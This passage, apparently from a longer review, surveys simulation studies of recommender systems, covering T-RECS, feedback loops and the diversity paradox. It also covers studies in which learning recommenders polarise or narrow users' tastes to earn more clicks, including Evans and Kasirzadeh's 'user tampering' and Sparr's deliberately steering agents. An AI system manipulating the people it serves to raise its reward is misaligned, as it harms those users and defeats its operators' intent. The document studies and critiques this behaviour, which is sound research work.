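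T-RECS's default users always choose something and never leave. The program also skips any period in which nobody interacts with anything, so a step doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time. T-RECS therefore has no return times and cannot measure retention.

The recommender updates its predictions after every step unless the researcher turns this off. Real services usually update more slowly. Yao and colleagues write that companies very rarely update a model's parameters after every new observation, because the infrastructure is too difficult to build.

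### Two profiles for every user

T-RECS's *Source code for components.users* stores each user's true profile and true score for every item separately from the recommender's estimates of both. Users choose items by their true scores, while the recommender chooses items by its estimates. Researchers can therefore see whether recommendations changed because the user changed or because the recommender learned more about them.

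A setting called drift, between 0 and 1, controls how far a user's true profile turns towards each item she consumes. At 0, the default, her tastes never change. At 1, a single item turns her profile to point in exactly the same direction as the item's attributes. If θ is the angle between the profile u and the item v, and d is the drift, the angle after she consumes the item is (1 − d)θ. For vectors of length 1, the new profile is

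u′ = [sin((1 − d)θ)·u + sin(dθ)·v] / sin θ.

Suppose a user likes only topic A, so her profile is (1, 0), and she consumes an item with the attributes (0, 1), which is purely about topic B. The angle is 90 degrees. With a drift of 0.1, her profile turns by 9 degrees, to (0.99, 0.16). After ten such items, the angle that remains is 90 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 31 degrees, and her profile is (0.52, 0.85). She now prefers B. (The documentation describes only the change in direction. Anyone using vectors of other lengths should print a profile before and after an update, because a longer profile would raise all of the user's positive scores.)

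Under this rule, a user's profile moves only when she consumes something, so the rule produces induced preference shift but no exogenous drift. It also has no equivalent of quality, so every item she consumes pulls her profile towards it, even one she chose only because the rest of the slate was worse.

To shift this user's tastes towards B, the recommender has to withhold topic A. She always picks her favourite item, so if every slate includes an A item, she chooses it and her tastes stay the same. After seven slates containing only B, her profile is closer to B than to A, and from then on she picks B even from mixed slates.

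The same example shows why prediction error is a poor measure of how much a recommender has learned. A recommender might wrongly predict that the user likes only B and never revise that prediction. At first, its mean squared error over one A item and one B item is 1. After it has shown her ten B items, the error falls to 0.15 because her preferences have shifted towards B, although the recommender has learned nothing. A researcher who saw only the error would think that the recommender was learning more about people's preferences.

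Because default users make no random choices, two runs that start from the same profiles can differ only through what the recommender shows. This avoids the problem with shared random numbers in RecoGym. But T-RECS saves users' states only if the researcher asks for it, and then it saves their true scores for every item, not their profiles. Those scores are enough to detect a change in taste if the researcher compares the same items at each step. An option that randomises the recommendations draws its random numbers from outside the simulator's seeded generator, so runs that use it may not be repeatable.

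Users' profiles would change even if they chose everything themselves, so a suitable baseline is to show each user the entire catalogue. If their tastes narrow just as quickly with this baseline, the recommender isn't responsible for the narrowing.

### Feedback loops and homogenisation

To test the toolkit, Lucherini and colleagues repeated a 2018 study by Chaney and colleagues of what happens when a recommender learns from data shaped by its own recommendations. Chaney and colleagues called this algorithmic confounding and found that it makes people's behaviour more alike than it would be if everyone saw the items that suited them best.

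In the repeated study, ten new items appeared at each of 100 steps. Users knew only roughly how much they would enjoy an item, paid more attention to some list positions than to others, and never consumed the same item twice. Lucherini and colleagues compared recommenders based on popularity, item content, patterns in all users' choices, and the choices of a user's contacts. They also included a random recommender and an ideal one that used each user's true enjoyment of each item. They ran each recommender 400 times in each of two modes. In the first mode, the recommender showed random items for 50 steps, trained once, and then stayed fixed. In the second, it showed random items for ten steps and then retrained at every step.

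The researchers measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two users have both consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If two users have each consumed 20 items and share eight of them, the index is 8/32, or 0.25. The researchers paired each user with the one most similar to her according to the recommender, calculated the index for each pair, and subtracted the index for the same pair under the ideal recommender. They did this because people with similar tastes would choose some of the same things anyway.

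As in the original study, users became much more alike when the recommender kept retraining. When it trained only once, their similarity mostly rose right after training, then fell or grew more slowly. Random recommendations led to about as much similarity as ideal ones. *T-RECS* by Lucherini, Sun and Narayanan, an earlier summary of the replication, reports that the content-based and popularity recommenders both led users to choose more similar items than the ideal recommender did.

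Retraining is probably not the only cause of the difference between the two modes. The recommender that retrained chose items for 90 of the 100 steps, while the one that trained once chose them for only 50. The retrained recommender could also recommend new items, while the other was limited to those from its random phase. A fairer comparison would give both recommenders the same random phase and the same catalogue.

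The replication is weaker support for the original finding than it might seem. Lucherini and colleagues worked only from the published description, which left many details open, such as whether a new item could appear on a user's slate more than once. They tried several interpretations and chose the one whose results looked most like the original's. This shows that the finding can be reproduced, but the results from the rejected interpretations would better show how robust it is.

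Consumption became more alike because the recommender changed what people saw. Users' underlying tastes played no part in the change, which is the most important feature of the design for studying manipulation.

The second replication has no recommender. Goel and colleagues had simulated how posts spread on Twitter with a model of infection, in which each person who shares a post may pass it on to their contacts. They found that popular posts often spread through accounts with many followers instead of passing from person to person in long chains. Lucherini and colleagues ran about 2.1 million simulations, compared with 25 million in the original, on networks of a million users. At the settings that had best matched Twitter, about one post in a thousand reached at least 100 people, as in the original study. The correlation between how many people a post reached and how far it spread from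 person to person was also close, at 0.086 compared with about 0.1. This is good evidence that the toolkit can handle large populations, but it doesn't test how the toolkit models tastes.

Finally, Lucherini and colleagues let creators adapt, as some of RecSim NG's content providers do. Creators started out making a broad range of items and shifted towards whichever of their own items users had just chosen. Each creator's output narrowed over time, especially under the popularity recommender and the one based on users' contacts, but also under random recommendations. A creator who happens to get clicks on a jazz video makes more jazz, and more of her clicks then come from jazz, so some narrowing would occur under any recommender.

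The paper also claims that narrower creators made users more alike. As evidence, it reports that the average distance between what pairs of users consumed grew beyond what the ideal recommender required. But a growing distance would mean users were becoming less alike, so either the reported direction of the change or the interpretation must be wrong.

### Users built as probes

Yao and colleagues took almost the opposite approach and simulated very simple users. They argue that a realistic user model is at least as hard to build as a good recommender, and that simple users can reveal more about what a recommender does. Their "lazy" user always accepts the top recommendation, another picks from the slate at random, and a third favours items near the top. None of these users has any preferences, so what they consume reflects the recommender alone.

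A fourth kind of user has a preference of adjustable strength for one attribute, such as popularity. Suppose a slate holds one popular item (attribute value 1) and one obscure item (value 0). At a strength of 2, the user picks the popular item 88% of the time, and at a strength of −2, only 12% of the time. Running the same recommender with a range of such users shows how much its recommendations change to match different preferences. It can also uncover rare but harmful cases that an average over all users would hide. For example, if only a few people would skip meals for dessert, the average wouldn't show whether the recommender encourages them to do so.

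Yao and colleagues tested a recommender trained on film ratings and a large commercial one. They found that the amount of popular content a user received changed greatly during a simulation and depended strongly on the user's preferences. Because the simulated users follow fixed rules, these results are not evidence about how recommenders affect users' tastes.

Other toolkits have narrower aims. SIREN, by Bountouridis and colleagues, visualises and analyses the effects of recommenders on online news sites. Lucherini and colleagues consider RecLab the toolkit most similar to T-RECS, but it concentrates on comparing recommenders, while T-RECS makes it just as easy to vary how users choose and how creators behave. *Algorithmic Drift* (2024) adds two traits to its simulated users, resistance to the recommender and inertia in relying on its suggestions. It also proposes two measures of how far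 a recommender moves users' preferences over time.

### Following the recommender some of the time

The central setting in two recent studies of feedback loops is how often people follow recommendations. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) call this the adoption rate in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. At a rate of 0.3, a user chooses about three in ten purchases from the recommender's list and the other seven on her own.

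When she follows the recommender, the chance of each item depends only on the recommender's score for it, so her own tastes have no say. When she chooses for herself, she picks from a set in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are things she has often bought before, and 20% are things she has never bought. Her utility for item i is

V = c + G·log(1 + s) + λ/(1 + s) + noise,

where c is her average number of purchases, s is how often everyone has bought the item, G measures how unevenly she spreads her own purchases, and λ is the strength of a bonus for rare items. These utilities go into a multinomial logit.

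The user's individual tastes affect her choice only through the part of the set that comes from her own past purchases. The term c is the same for every item, so it has no effect on which one she picks. Apart from noise, two items with the same sales have the same utility for her. With λ = 1 and a G of 0.5, she is about 3.7 times as likely to pick an item with 99 sales as one with none. If G is 0, meaning she spreads her purchases evenly, she is about 2.7 times as likely to pick the unsold one. Barlacchi and colleagues describe the rule as a structured null model, and it is reasonable for studying markets. But these users have no interest vector, so the simulation can show changes in what people buy but not in what they like.

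Recommendations have a lasting effect on the simulated users. If a user buys an item because the recommender listed it, it can later become one of the habitual purchases she makes on her own. A real user might do this because she has acquired a taste for the item, or merely because she now knows it exists.

The 2025 study used purchase histories that Amazon customers had volunteered. After filtering, these contained about a million purchases by 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories. Barlacchi and colleagues found that the feedback loop made individuals' purchases more varied, mostly among medium and heavy buyers, but concentrated total demand on fewer items. Only some of the recommenders made users more alike.

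Individuals' purchases can become more varied while those of the population become less so, a pattern known as the diversity paradox. For example, four users might at first each buy a different favourite item (A, B, C or D) four times. A recommender then gets each of them to choose A for half of their purchases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Different items per user | 1 | 1.75 |
| A's share of all purchases | 25% | 62.5% |
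| Gini coefficient, all purchases | 0 | 0.375 |
| Gini coefficient, average user | 0 | 0 |
| Average Jaccard index between users | 0 | 0.42 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when every item sells equally and approaches 1 when one item accounts for nearly all sales, so a higher value means less diversity. For the whole population, Barlacchi and colleagues calculate it over the entire catalogue. For an individual, they include only the items that person has bought.

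That second choice is a problem because the individual figure then measures how evenly a user spreads her purchases and ignores how many different things she buys. In the table, it doesn't reflect the change at all. It can even move in the wrong direction. Someone who has bought coffee five times and nothing else has a coefficient of 0, the most diverse score possible. If she then buys one book, her coefficient rises to 0.33, so her purchases look less diverse after she tries something new. Counting the different items each user buys would be a useful check on any result that depends on this measure.

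### The diversity paradox over time

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) studies the same question with a similar model and two datasets. One covers 1,021 Amazon customers and 1,448 items, and the other 366 Last.fm listeners and 9,254 artists. The recommenders retrain periodically rather than at every step, which is closer to commercial practice.

At the end of the simulations, individual diversity was higher at higher adoption rates, which agrees with the earlier study. But when the adoption rate was held fixed, individual diversity fell over time under every recommender and in both datasets. The adoption rate mainly affected the level of diversity and had little effect on how it changed over time.

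Both results can be true at once. In an invented example, diversity falls from 0.5 to 0.4 when users rarely follow the recommender, and from 0.6 to 0.5 when they often do. Comparing only the final values suggests that following the recommender makes people more diverse, even though everyone has become less diverse over time.

Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the individual half of the paradox largely comes from comparing end points. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that recommenders cause the decline. If diversity falls in much the same way at every adoption rate, the cause may be something else, such as the users' choice rule, which draws 40% of the options from things they have often bought before and so tends to reinforce their habits. The natural baseline is an adoption rate of zero. If diversity falls just as fast there, the decline would happen without a recommender.

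The 2026 results for collective diversity are more mixed. Greater adoption often concentrated demand on popular items, but the effect depended on the recommender and on whether people were buying products or listening to music.

### An effect without an incentive

If a T-RECS study with drift switched on found that a recommender had narrowed everyone's tastes, it would have measured an effect on users, but it would not have shown that the recommender narrowed their tastes because doing so served its objective.

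Most recommenders in these studies learn to predict what users will choose next, then show the items with the highest predictions. The basic recommender in T-RECS has no reward and doesn't estimate what a user will want later. A user with the profile (0.8, 0.6) likes topic A somewhat more than topic B, so a recommender that knows her profile and shows one item per step will show her A. With a drift of 0.1, her profile after ten steps is (0.97, 0.22), and she has lost most of her interest in B.

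The change in her tastes raises her total score for the items she consumed over the ten steps from 8.0 to 9.1. This is a side effect, because the recommender would have shown A at every step even if her tastes had stayed the same. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive may be present, but this recommender isn't pursuing it.

A researcher could test for pursuit by comparing a recommender trained on users whose tastes can change with one trained on users whose tastes are fixed, as suggested for the SlateQ environment. None of the population studies described here makes that comparison.

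The distinction matters for what to do about a harmful effect. Lengthening or shortening a recommender's planning horizon won't help if it doesn't plan, whereas adding variety to its lists or retraining it less often might. If a recommender does gain by changing people, a rule that adds variety may only lead it to find another way of changing them, and the reward itself needs attention. (Retrained predictors can acquire such an incentive without planning if someone repeatedly keeps whichever version earns the most.)

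For the person harmed, losing a taste as a side effect is as much a loss as losing it through manipulation, and that alone makes population studies worth doing.

### What T-RECS would need

T-RECS meets two of the four conditions for revealing a manipulation incentive. Recommendations can change users' tastes when drift is above zero, and the program can record the true scores. To meet the other two, a researcher would have to add a reward and a learner that can plan ahead.

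Clicks won't work as the reward without a further change, because every default user consumes exactly one item per step, so all recommenders get the same number of clicks. The researcher could let users refuse a slate by adding a null item like the one in the multinomial logit, or make the reward depend on how much users like what they consume.

Suppose the reward is the user's true score for the item multiplied by a payment, which is 1 for topic A and 1.5 for topic B. The user starts at (1, 0), the drift is 0.1, and the recommender shows one item per step. Always showing A earns 1 point a step. Always showing B earns nothing at first, but its total passes A's after 17 steps and reaches 66 points after 50 steps, compared with 50 for A. If the drift is zero, showing B never earns anything. The retrained predictors that come with T-RECS would show A in both cases if their estimates were accurate,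 so only a recommender that plans ahead has a reason to switch to B.

A learner would have to plan far ahead to choose B over A from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no end to the interaction, always showing B is worth only about 9 points, while always showing A is worth 10.

A learner of this kind would be fairly easy to add to T-RECS. Each new recommender needs a rule for updating itself after users respond, and that rule could train a policy on rewards. Since the program simulates all users in parallel, a run with a thousand users would produce a thousand histories. But users' altered tastes carry over from step to step, so the researcher would have to start a fresh simulation for each round of training. Otherwise, only the first round would begin with unaltered users.

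The researcher could then make the SlateQ comparison by training the learner once with drift on and once with drift set to zero. The researcher could also go beyond that comparison by running an ordinary retrained predictor on the same initial users with drift on, since any change in tastes under the predictor would be a side effect of serving predicted preferences.

Running this test on a whole population could also show whether the recommender makes users more alike, which a single simulated user can't show. If topic B yields more reward for everybody, a recommender that plans ahead would push people with different tastes towards preferring B. Users also became more alike in the study by Chaney and colleagues, but they still liked different things. The Jaccard index would rise in both cases, but the true scores would distinguish them by showing whether people's tastes had converged.

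## Two small environments built to test for manipulation

T-RECS can show that a recommender has changed its users, but its standard recommenders aren't rewarded for doing so. Two smaller environments add that reward. In the first, by Krueger and colleagues, a recommender predicts clicks better if its users' tastes become narrower. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes the second, in which a recommender gets more clicks if its users become more partisan. Standard training methods produced recommenders that took advantage of this in both environments, though the evidence is clearer in the second.

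### Users who come to like what they see

Krueger and colleagues introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm causes. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm makes crashes rarer by prompting drivers to brake. The term doesn't cover a crash-prediction system trained in summer that encounters snowy roads in winter, because the system didn't cause the change. A recommender's inputs are its users, so the term covers both induced preference shift and changes the recommender causes in who uses the service.

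Their environment has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type x has a loyalty gₓ and an interest Wₓᵧ in each article type y. One step runs as follows:

1. The simulator draws a user, who is of type x with a probability proportional to exp(gₓ).
2. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts which type of article she will click, and puts an article of some type a at the top of the page.
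3. She clicks an article of type y with a probability proportional to exp(Wₓᵧ).
4. Her type's loyalty rises by 0.03 × Wₓₐ.
5. Her type's interest in a rises by 0.003, and the program then rescales all its interests so that the vector has length 1.

Step 4 changes the mix of users, because people visit more often when they like what they find. Step 5 changes their tastes. This is based on the illusory truth effect, the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. The top article has no effect on what the user clicks at that step, so the recommender can influence only later clicks.

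The mix of users can change faster than their tastes. A type with an interest of 0.9 in the articles it sees gains 0.027 in loyalty per visit. If all ten types start with equal loyalty and the other nine stay the same, this type's share of visits rises from 10% to 69% after it has visited 111 times. A type that liked only topic A would have to see topic B about 290 times before it liked both equally.

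The printed click rule can't be the one that produced the published results. With ten article types and interest vectors of length 1, even a user who cared about only one topic would click it 23% of the time, yet the paper reports accuracies above 60%. The program presumably makes users' choices follow their interests much more closely than the printed rule does.

### How selection can favour changing users

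Each recommender learns myopically, adjusting its network only to predict each click better. Population-based training then selects among many such recommenders in an outer loop.

Krueger and colleagues used 20 learners, each with its own copy of the environment and the same initial users. Every ten steps, the outer loop compared the learners' accuracy and overwrote the four worst networks with copies of the four best. Each copy then served the users already in its new environment.

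As with the two-topic user, this selection can reward changes in users that no learner planned. Suppose two learners initially predict equally well, and one type of user has two favourite topics. The first learner shows these users a mixture of both topics, while the second always shows them the same one. The second learner's users develop narrower tastes and become easier to predict, so it becomes slightly more accurate than the first and the outer loop copies it.

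In a simpler test that isolates this effect, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect in a version of the prisoner's dilemma played against its past self. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now but gains it a full point at the next step. Always cooperating therefore earns half a point more per step than always defecting, but a myopic agent, which optimizes only for the current step, should defect. Myopic agents rarely cooperated unless population-based training selected among them, and frequent selection made them more likely to cooperate.

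The agents cooperated even when the outer loop compared them after every step, before the reward for cooperating on that step had arrived. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop favored cooperators because of a correlation between successive actions. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is collecting the point it earned then.

The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero should always defect, but in 10 of 30 runs it ended up mostly cooperating. Without a favourable starting point, the agent always defected. Even so, the 10 runs are further evidence that myopia is weak protection.

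### What happened to the users

Krueger and colleagues ran the recommendation environment 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without it, using matching random seeds. They measured the change in tastes by the cosine distance between each user type's initial and current interests, which is zero if the two vectors point the same way. They measured the change in the mix of users by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

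Their graphs show that recommenders became accurate sooner with population-based training and reached higher accuracy. The mix of users and their tastes also changed faster, and tastes changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually made nearly all the visits. The pattern held for other settings as long as the types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

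It is hard to tell from this result how much of the extra change came from selecting recommenders because they change users. In this environment, even a recommender that simply serves users well changes them, because it mostly shows them their favourite topic, and seeing it strengthens their preference for it. Population-based training could therefore have increased the change just by producing more accurate recommenders.

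Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with more change in users when accuracy was above 60%, and with less change when it was below. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive to change users.

Timing alone could also explain why population-based training goes with less change in users at low accuracy and more at high accuracy. Recommenders trained this way reach a given accuracy earlier, when their users have had less time to drift. They then spend more of the run at high accuracy while the drift builds up.

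### Two attempts to remove the incentive

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. A learner that invests in changing its users then leaves the benefit to whichever learner gets those users next. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to its old users before the next selection.

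In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping cut cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from ever settling on cooperation.

In the recommendation environment, swapping did not significantly change the drift under population-based training, even with 20 learners and only ten steps between selections. The copies of the environment start with identical users but diverge, so a network that suits one copy may not suit the next. Krueger and colleagues consider swapping unsuitable for such cases.

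In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reused this environment to test a more direct remedy. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Users' tastes are their main example. Their training objective credits an agent with the effects of its actions, except those that pass through the delicate part.

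They illustrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent trained on the new objective calculates its reward as if the person would stay put, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender could respond to a change in a user's taste without being rewarded for causing it.

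In their version of the environment, a user clicks the recommended article with a probability equal to her interest in it. A user who likes all ten topics equally has an interest of 0.32 in each, while one who likes only one topic has an interest of 1 in it. The recommender therefore has an incentive to narrow the first user's tastes to match the second's, which could roughly triple its clicks.

To remove the incentive, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score that the outer loop uses to select learners. They calculated how well each learner would have done if users' interests had developed without its influence, and tried three ways of estimating those interests:

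- keep users' initial interests
- simulate the interests they would have developed under random recommendations
- assume that each user's favourite topic grows slightly at every step

Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, all three reduced the drift in tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and each added less than 15% to the training time. The mix of users changed as much as before, as intended, because Farquhar and colleagues regard building loyalty through good service as legitimate. The reduced drift suggests that population-based training had been rewarding changes in taste. It is stronger evidence of this than the comparison at equal accuracy, because only the selection score differed.

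Context swapping did worse in the same tests. It slowed learning at first, which reduced the drift, but later it improved accuracy and the drift grew. Farquhar and colleagues point out that each learner eventually returns to the same environments, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

Users' tastes still drifted under the new objective, as they did even under random recommendations, because removing the incentive doesn't remove side effects. If the articles that interest someone most also radicalise her, an accurate recommender will radicalise her whether or not it has an incentive to. The method also requires knowing users' true interests and how they would have developed otherwise. A simulator can supply both, but a real service would have to estimate them.

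### A political feed with three sources

In Evans and Kasirzadeh's environment, a recommender can change users only by showing them articles they are unlikely to click, so steering looks quite different from good service. The recommender shows each user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has a click probability for each source, and the recommender earns one point per click. It sees only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the user has clicked.

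Users become more partisan when they see the other side's articles. Each time the recommender shows a left-wing user a right-wing article, whether or not she clicks it, her probability of clicking left-wing articles is multiplied by a random number between 1.01 and 1.10 (an average increase of 5.5%), until it reaches a maximum of 0.75. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way, while centrists never change.

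Evans and Kasirzadeh trained their recommender on five users: the three below and mirror images of the first two. The last two columns show the expected clicks for a recommender that already knows the user's type, assuming the average increase of 5.5%:

| User | Left | Centre | Right | Favourite source only | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 12.0 | 14.8 |
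| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 11.6 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

For the strong-left user, the best plan is to show 11 right-wing articles, which raises her probability of clicking left-wing ones from 0.40 to 0.72, and then 19 left-wing articles. The first right-wing article reduces expected clicks by 0.3 but adds 0.022 to the click probability of every later left-wing recommendation, so it takes 14 of those to make up the loss. Steering her is therefore worthwhile only if the session lasts at least 15 steps. The discount factor of 0.999 makes almost no difference over 30 steps.

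### What counts as user tampering

Evans and Kasirzadeh give a causal definition of manipulation, which they call user tampering. They start with an example of two students, Alice and Bob, who clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click an article about federal politics. An accurate causal model therefore needs a variable for the user's preferences, opinions and interests, even though the recommender can't observe it.

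They draw the model as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. One path runs from a recommendation to the user's preferences, then to her later clicks, and then to the reward. If the recommender can gain reward along this path by shifting her preferences, it has what they call an instrumental goal to do so, and user tampering is *learnable*.

A recommender won't necessarily learn every behaviour that is learnable, so they define *exploiting* user tampering separately. A recommender exploits it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made had it been trained the same way in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

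This second definition resembles the comparison suggested for SlateQ, but it may be too broad. A recommender that changed someone's tastes by accident and then adapted to the new tastes could meet the definition, because it would also behave differently if tastes stayed fixed.

### What the agent learned

Evans and Kasirzadeh trained the recommender by Q-learning, drawing one of the five users at random for each session, and then tested it on each user 10,000 times. With left-wing users it followed a three-part strategy:

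1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist articles and so found out what kind of user it was dealing with.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked.
3. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles to users who were now more likely to click them.

It did the reverse with right-wing users. For the centrist, whom it could not change, it recommended sources roughly in proportion to her initial preferences. It used the same strategies with four users it had not seen in training, including one whose probabilities were 0.5 for left-wing articles and 0.05 for the others.

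The second phase is strong evidence of steering. By then the recommender had good evidence that the user preferred left-wing articles, yet it showed her right-wing ones, which lost clicks in the short run. Training another agent with the polarising effect switched off would apply the paper's definition directly and measure how much the agent gained from that effect.

That gain was probably small. Evans and Kasirzadeh compared the agent with random recommendations and with a simple baseline that picks sources at random for ten steps, then always shows the source with the best click rate so far. The baseline earned about as much as the trained agent.

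A rough calculation for the strong-left user is consistent with this. If the agent shows her four left-wing and four centrist articles, then seven right-wing ones and finally 15 left-wing ones, it would get 11.4 clicks on average. If it replaced the right-wing articles with left-wing ones, it would get 10.8, so steering adds only about 6%. The baseline would get 11.7 if it always identified her favourite source, and somewhat less in practice.

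The baseline also polarises users by accident. On average, 3.3 of its ten random articles come from the opposing side, which is enough to raise the strong-left user's probability of clicking left-wing articles from 0.40 to about 0.48. The baseline is therefore a poor measure of how well a recommender could perform without changing users.

Evans and Kasirzadeh find it more worrying that the agent repeatedly learned to polarise users even though a policy that did so only by chance performed about as well. This suggests that even a small advantage can be enough for an agent to learn a policy. But a company would also have given up very little by choosing the simpler policy.

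### Steering on purpose

In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) asks what would happen if someone wanted a recommender to change people's politics. Each simulated user has a belief between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right), and articles come in seven political categories. Articles close to a user's belief pull it towards them, while distant ones push it away. Unlike users in the other two environments, these users may leave for good if too many recommendations fail to interest them.

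Sparr trained one agent to maximise all clicks, another only clicks on far-left and far-right articles, and a third only clicks on centrist and moderately partisan ones. He tested them on the same 1,000 simulated users, along with random recommendations and a handwritten baseline:

| Recommender | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Handwritten baseline | 61% | 20% |
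| Trained on all clicks | 60% | 15% |
| Trained on extreme clicks | 59% | 18% |
| Trained on moderate clicks | 51% | 23% |

Both deliberate manipulators shifted beliefs in the intended direction. The polarising agent typically began with articles close to a moderate user's views. It moved on to extreme articles once the user was clicking regularly, because engaged users were easier to influence in this simulation. It had the most trouble with centrists, about half of whom left.

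Polarising users lowered the click rate by only one percentage point compared with the agent trained on all clicks, so a platform that monitored clicks alone would probably not notice. Moderating users' views lowered it by nine points. Sparr suggests that this was harder because the moderating agent couldn't use the repulsion effect.

These agents don't show that an ordinary recommender has an incentive to manipulate, because their rewards favoured one kind of content from the start. The agent trained on all clicks is a better test, and it changed users' beliefs fairly little on average. A user's chance of clicking depends mainly on how close an article is to her own belief, and there are articles for every belief, so extremists bring this agent no more reward than moderates do.

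### Did the designers build in the result?

The same objection applies to both test environments. Their designers decided that recommendations would change users and that changed users would earn the recommender more reward, so it may seem unsurprising that recommenders then changed them.

The experiments still test whether ordinary training will find and use such a weakness when the reward has no term for it. Training could have failed to do so. In the prisoner's dilemma, the myopic learners ignored the delayed gain until Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop, without changing the rewards. In Pantea's RecSim environment, the learners never managed to guide users towards better items.

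This is a better defence of the first experiment than of the second. Evans and Kasirzadeh chose Q-learning with a table of values because it is guaranteed to find the best policy if it gets enough training. Once we have calculated that steering users increases the reward, the only open question is whether the agent will discover this in a practical amount of training. The result is still informative, because the agent had to do so from click counts, in a table with almost two million possible states. It doesn't show that the neural networks used by large services would find the same strategy, which Evans and Kasirzadeh leave to future work.

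The result also depends heavily on the size of the polarising effect. If each opposing article raised the strong-left user's click probability by 2.75% instead of 5.5%, the maximum gain from steering would fall from 23% to 0.2%. Over 300 steps, however, an increase of 0.3% per article would be enough to make steering worthwhile, provided the effect didn't wear off. Applying the experiment to a real service would therefore require good estimates of how strong the effect is and how long it lasts.

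Evans and Kasirzadeh based the effect on a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. This finding supports the direction of the effect in some circumstances, but it doesn't show that each opposing article makes people several per cent more likely to click on their own side's articles, or that such increases accumulate. Real users might also close the app after a few articles they disliked, which the simulated users cannot do.

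Evans and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their simulated users are highly simplified. In the first version of the paper, they still concluded that a media recommender built solely with reinforcement learning must be either unsafe or almost certainly commercially unviable. In a later version, they urge "significant caution" until developers have practical safeguards, which is closer to what an experiment with five invented users can support.

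## Measuring induced preference shift: the environment of Carroll and colleagues

In both small environments, the researchers wrote the rules by which users change and could read each user's tastes from the program, neither of which a real service can do. Carroll and colleagues built their 2022 environment to test whether a company could use ordinary logs to estimate a recommender's effect on users' tastes before deploying it, and whether a penalty on that effect would stop the recommender from steering those tastes. Both methods worked fairly well in simulation, but the estimates were worst for the recommenders that steered most, and someone has to decide which tastes the penalty should protect.

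### Tastes and items as directions

A user's preference u and an item x are both arrows of length 1, so a single angle describes each of them. Engagement is the dot product x·u, which equals the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The program divides the circle into 36 directions, 10° apart. In the slides for their conference talk, Carroll and colleagues illustrate preferences with an axis from "sensationalized news" to "dry journalism".

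A slate in this environment is a mixture instead of a list. It gives the share s(x) of content that points in each direction. The probability that the user chooses an item in direction x is proportional to

s(x) · exp(β x·u).

This is the multinomial logit with the shares as extra weights. There is no null item, so the user always chooses something. If β is 0, she picks in proportion to the shares, and the larger β is, the more reliably she picks what she likes.

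### Choosing what to want

The rule for changing tastes comes from economics. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, propose that people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. When someone considers a new worldview, she judges her future partly by the values she holds now and partly by those she would hold after adopting it. A trait called mindset flexibility determines how much each set of values counts.

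Carroll and colleagues add a belief about future slates. After seeing a slate, the user expects later ones to contain each direction in proportion to s(x)³, because people overestimate how common something is if it comes easily to mind. Cubing exaggerates whatever the slate has most of. She then gives each possible new taste u′ the value

V(u′) = E[λ x·u + (1 − λ) x·u′],

where x is an item she expects to consume and λ is 0.9. The first term is how much she would enjoy her future consumption by her current taste, and the second is how much she would enjoy it by the new one. She adopts u′ with a probability proportional to exp(β_d V(u′)), where β_d controls how reliably she picks the taste with the highest value.

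The printed formula draws x from the expected slate alone. Taken literally, this would make the first term the same for every new taste, so the user's current taste would not affect her next one. Random slates would also spread tastes evenly around the circle, which is not what the paper reports. In the original theory, according to the online appendix by Bernheim and colleagues (2020), a person's future action depends on the worldview she adopts. The example below likewise assumes that the items a user chooses depend on her new taste.

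Suppose a user's taste points to 130°. Her slate has 40% of its content at 130° and 60% at 210°, which she enjoys much less (cos 80° = 0.17). For simplicity, β is 2 everywhere, β_d is 10, and she considers only 130° and 210° as tastes for the next step.

1. She chooses an item at 130° with a probability of 78%, although most of the slate is at 210°.
2. She now expects future slates to be 77% content at 210° and 23% at 130°.
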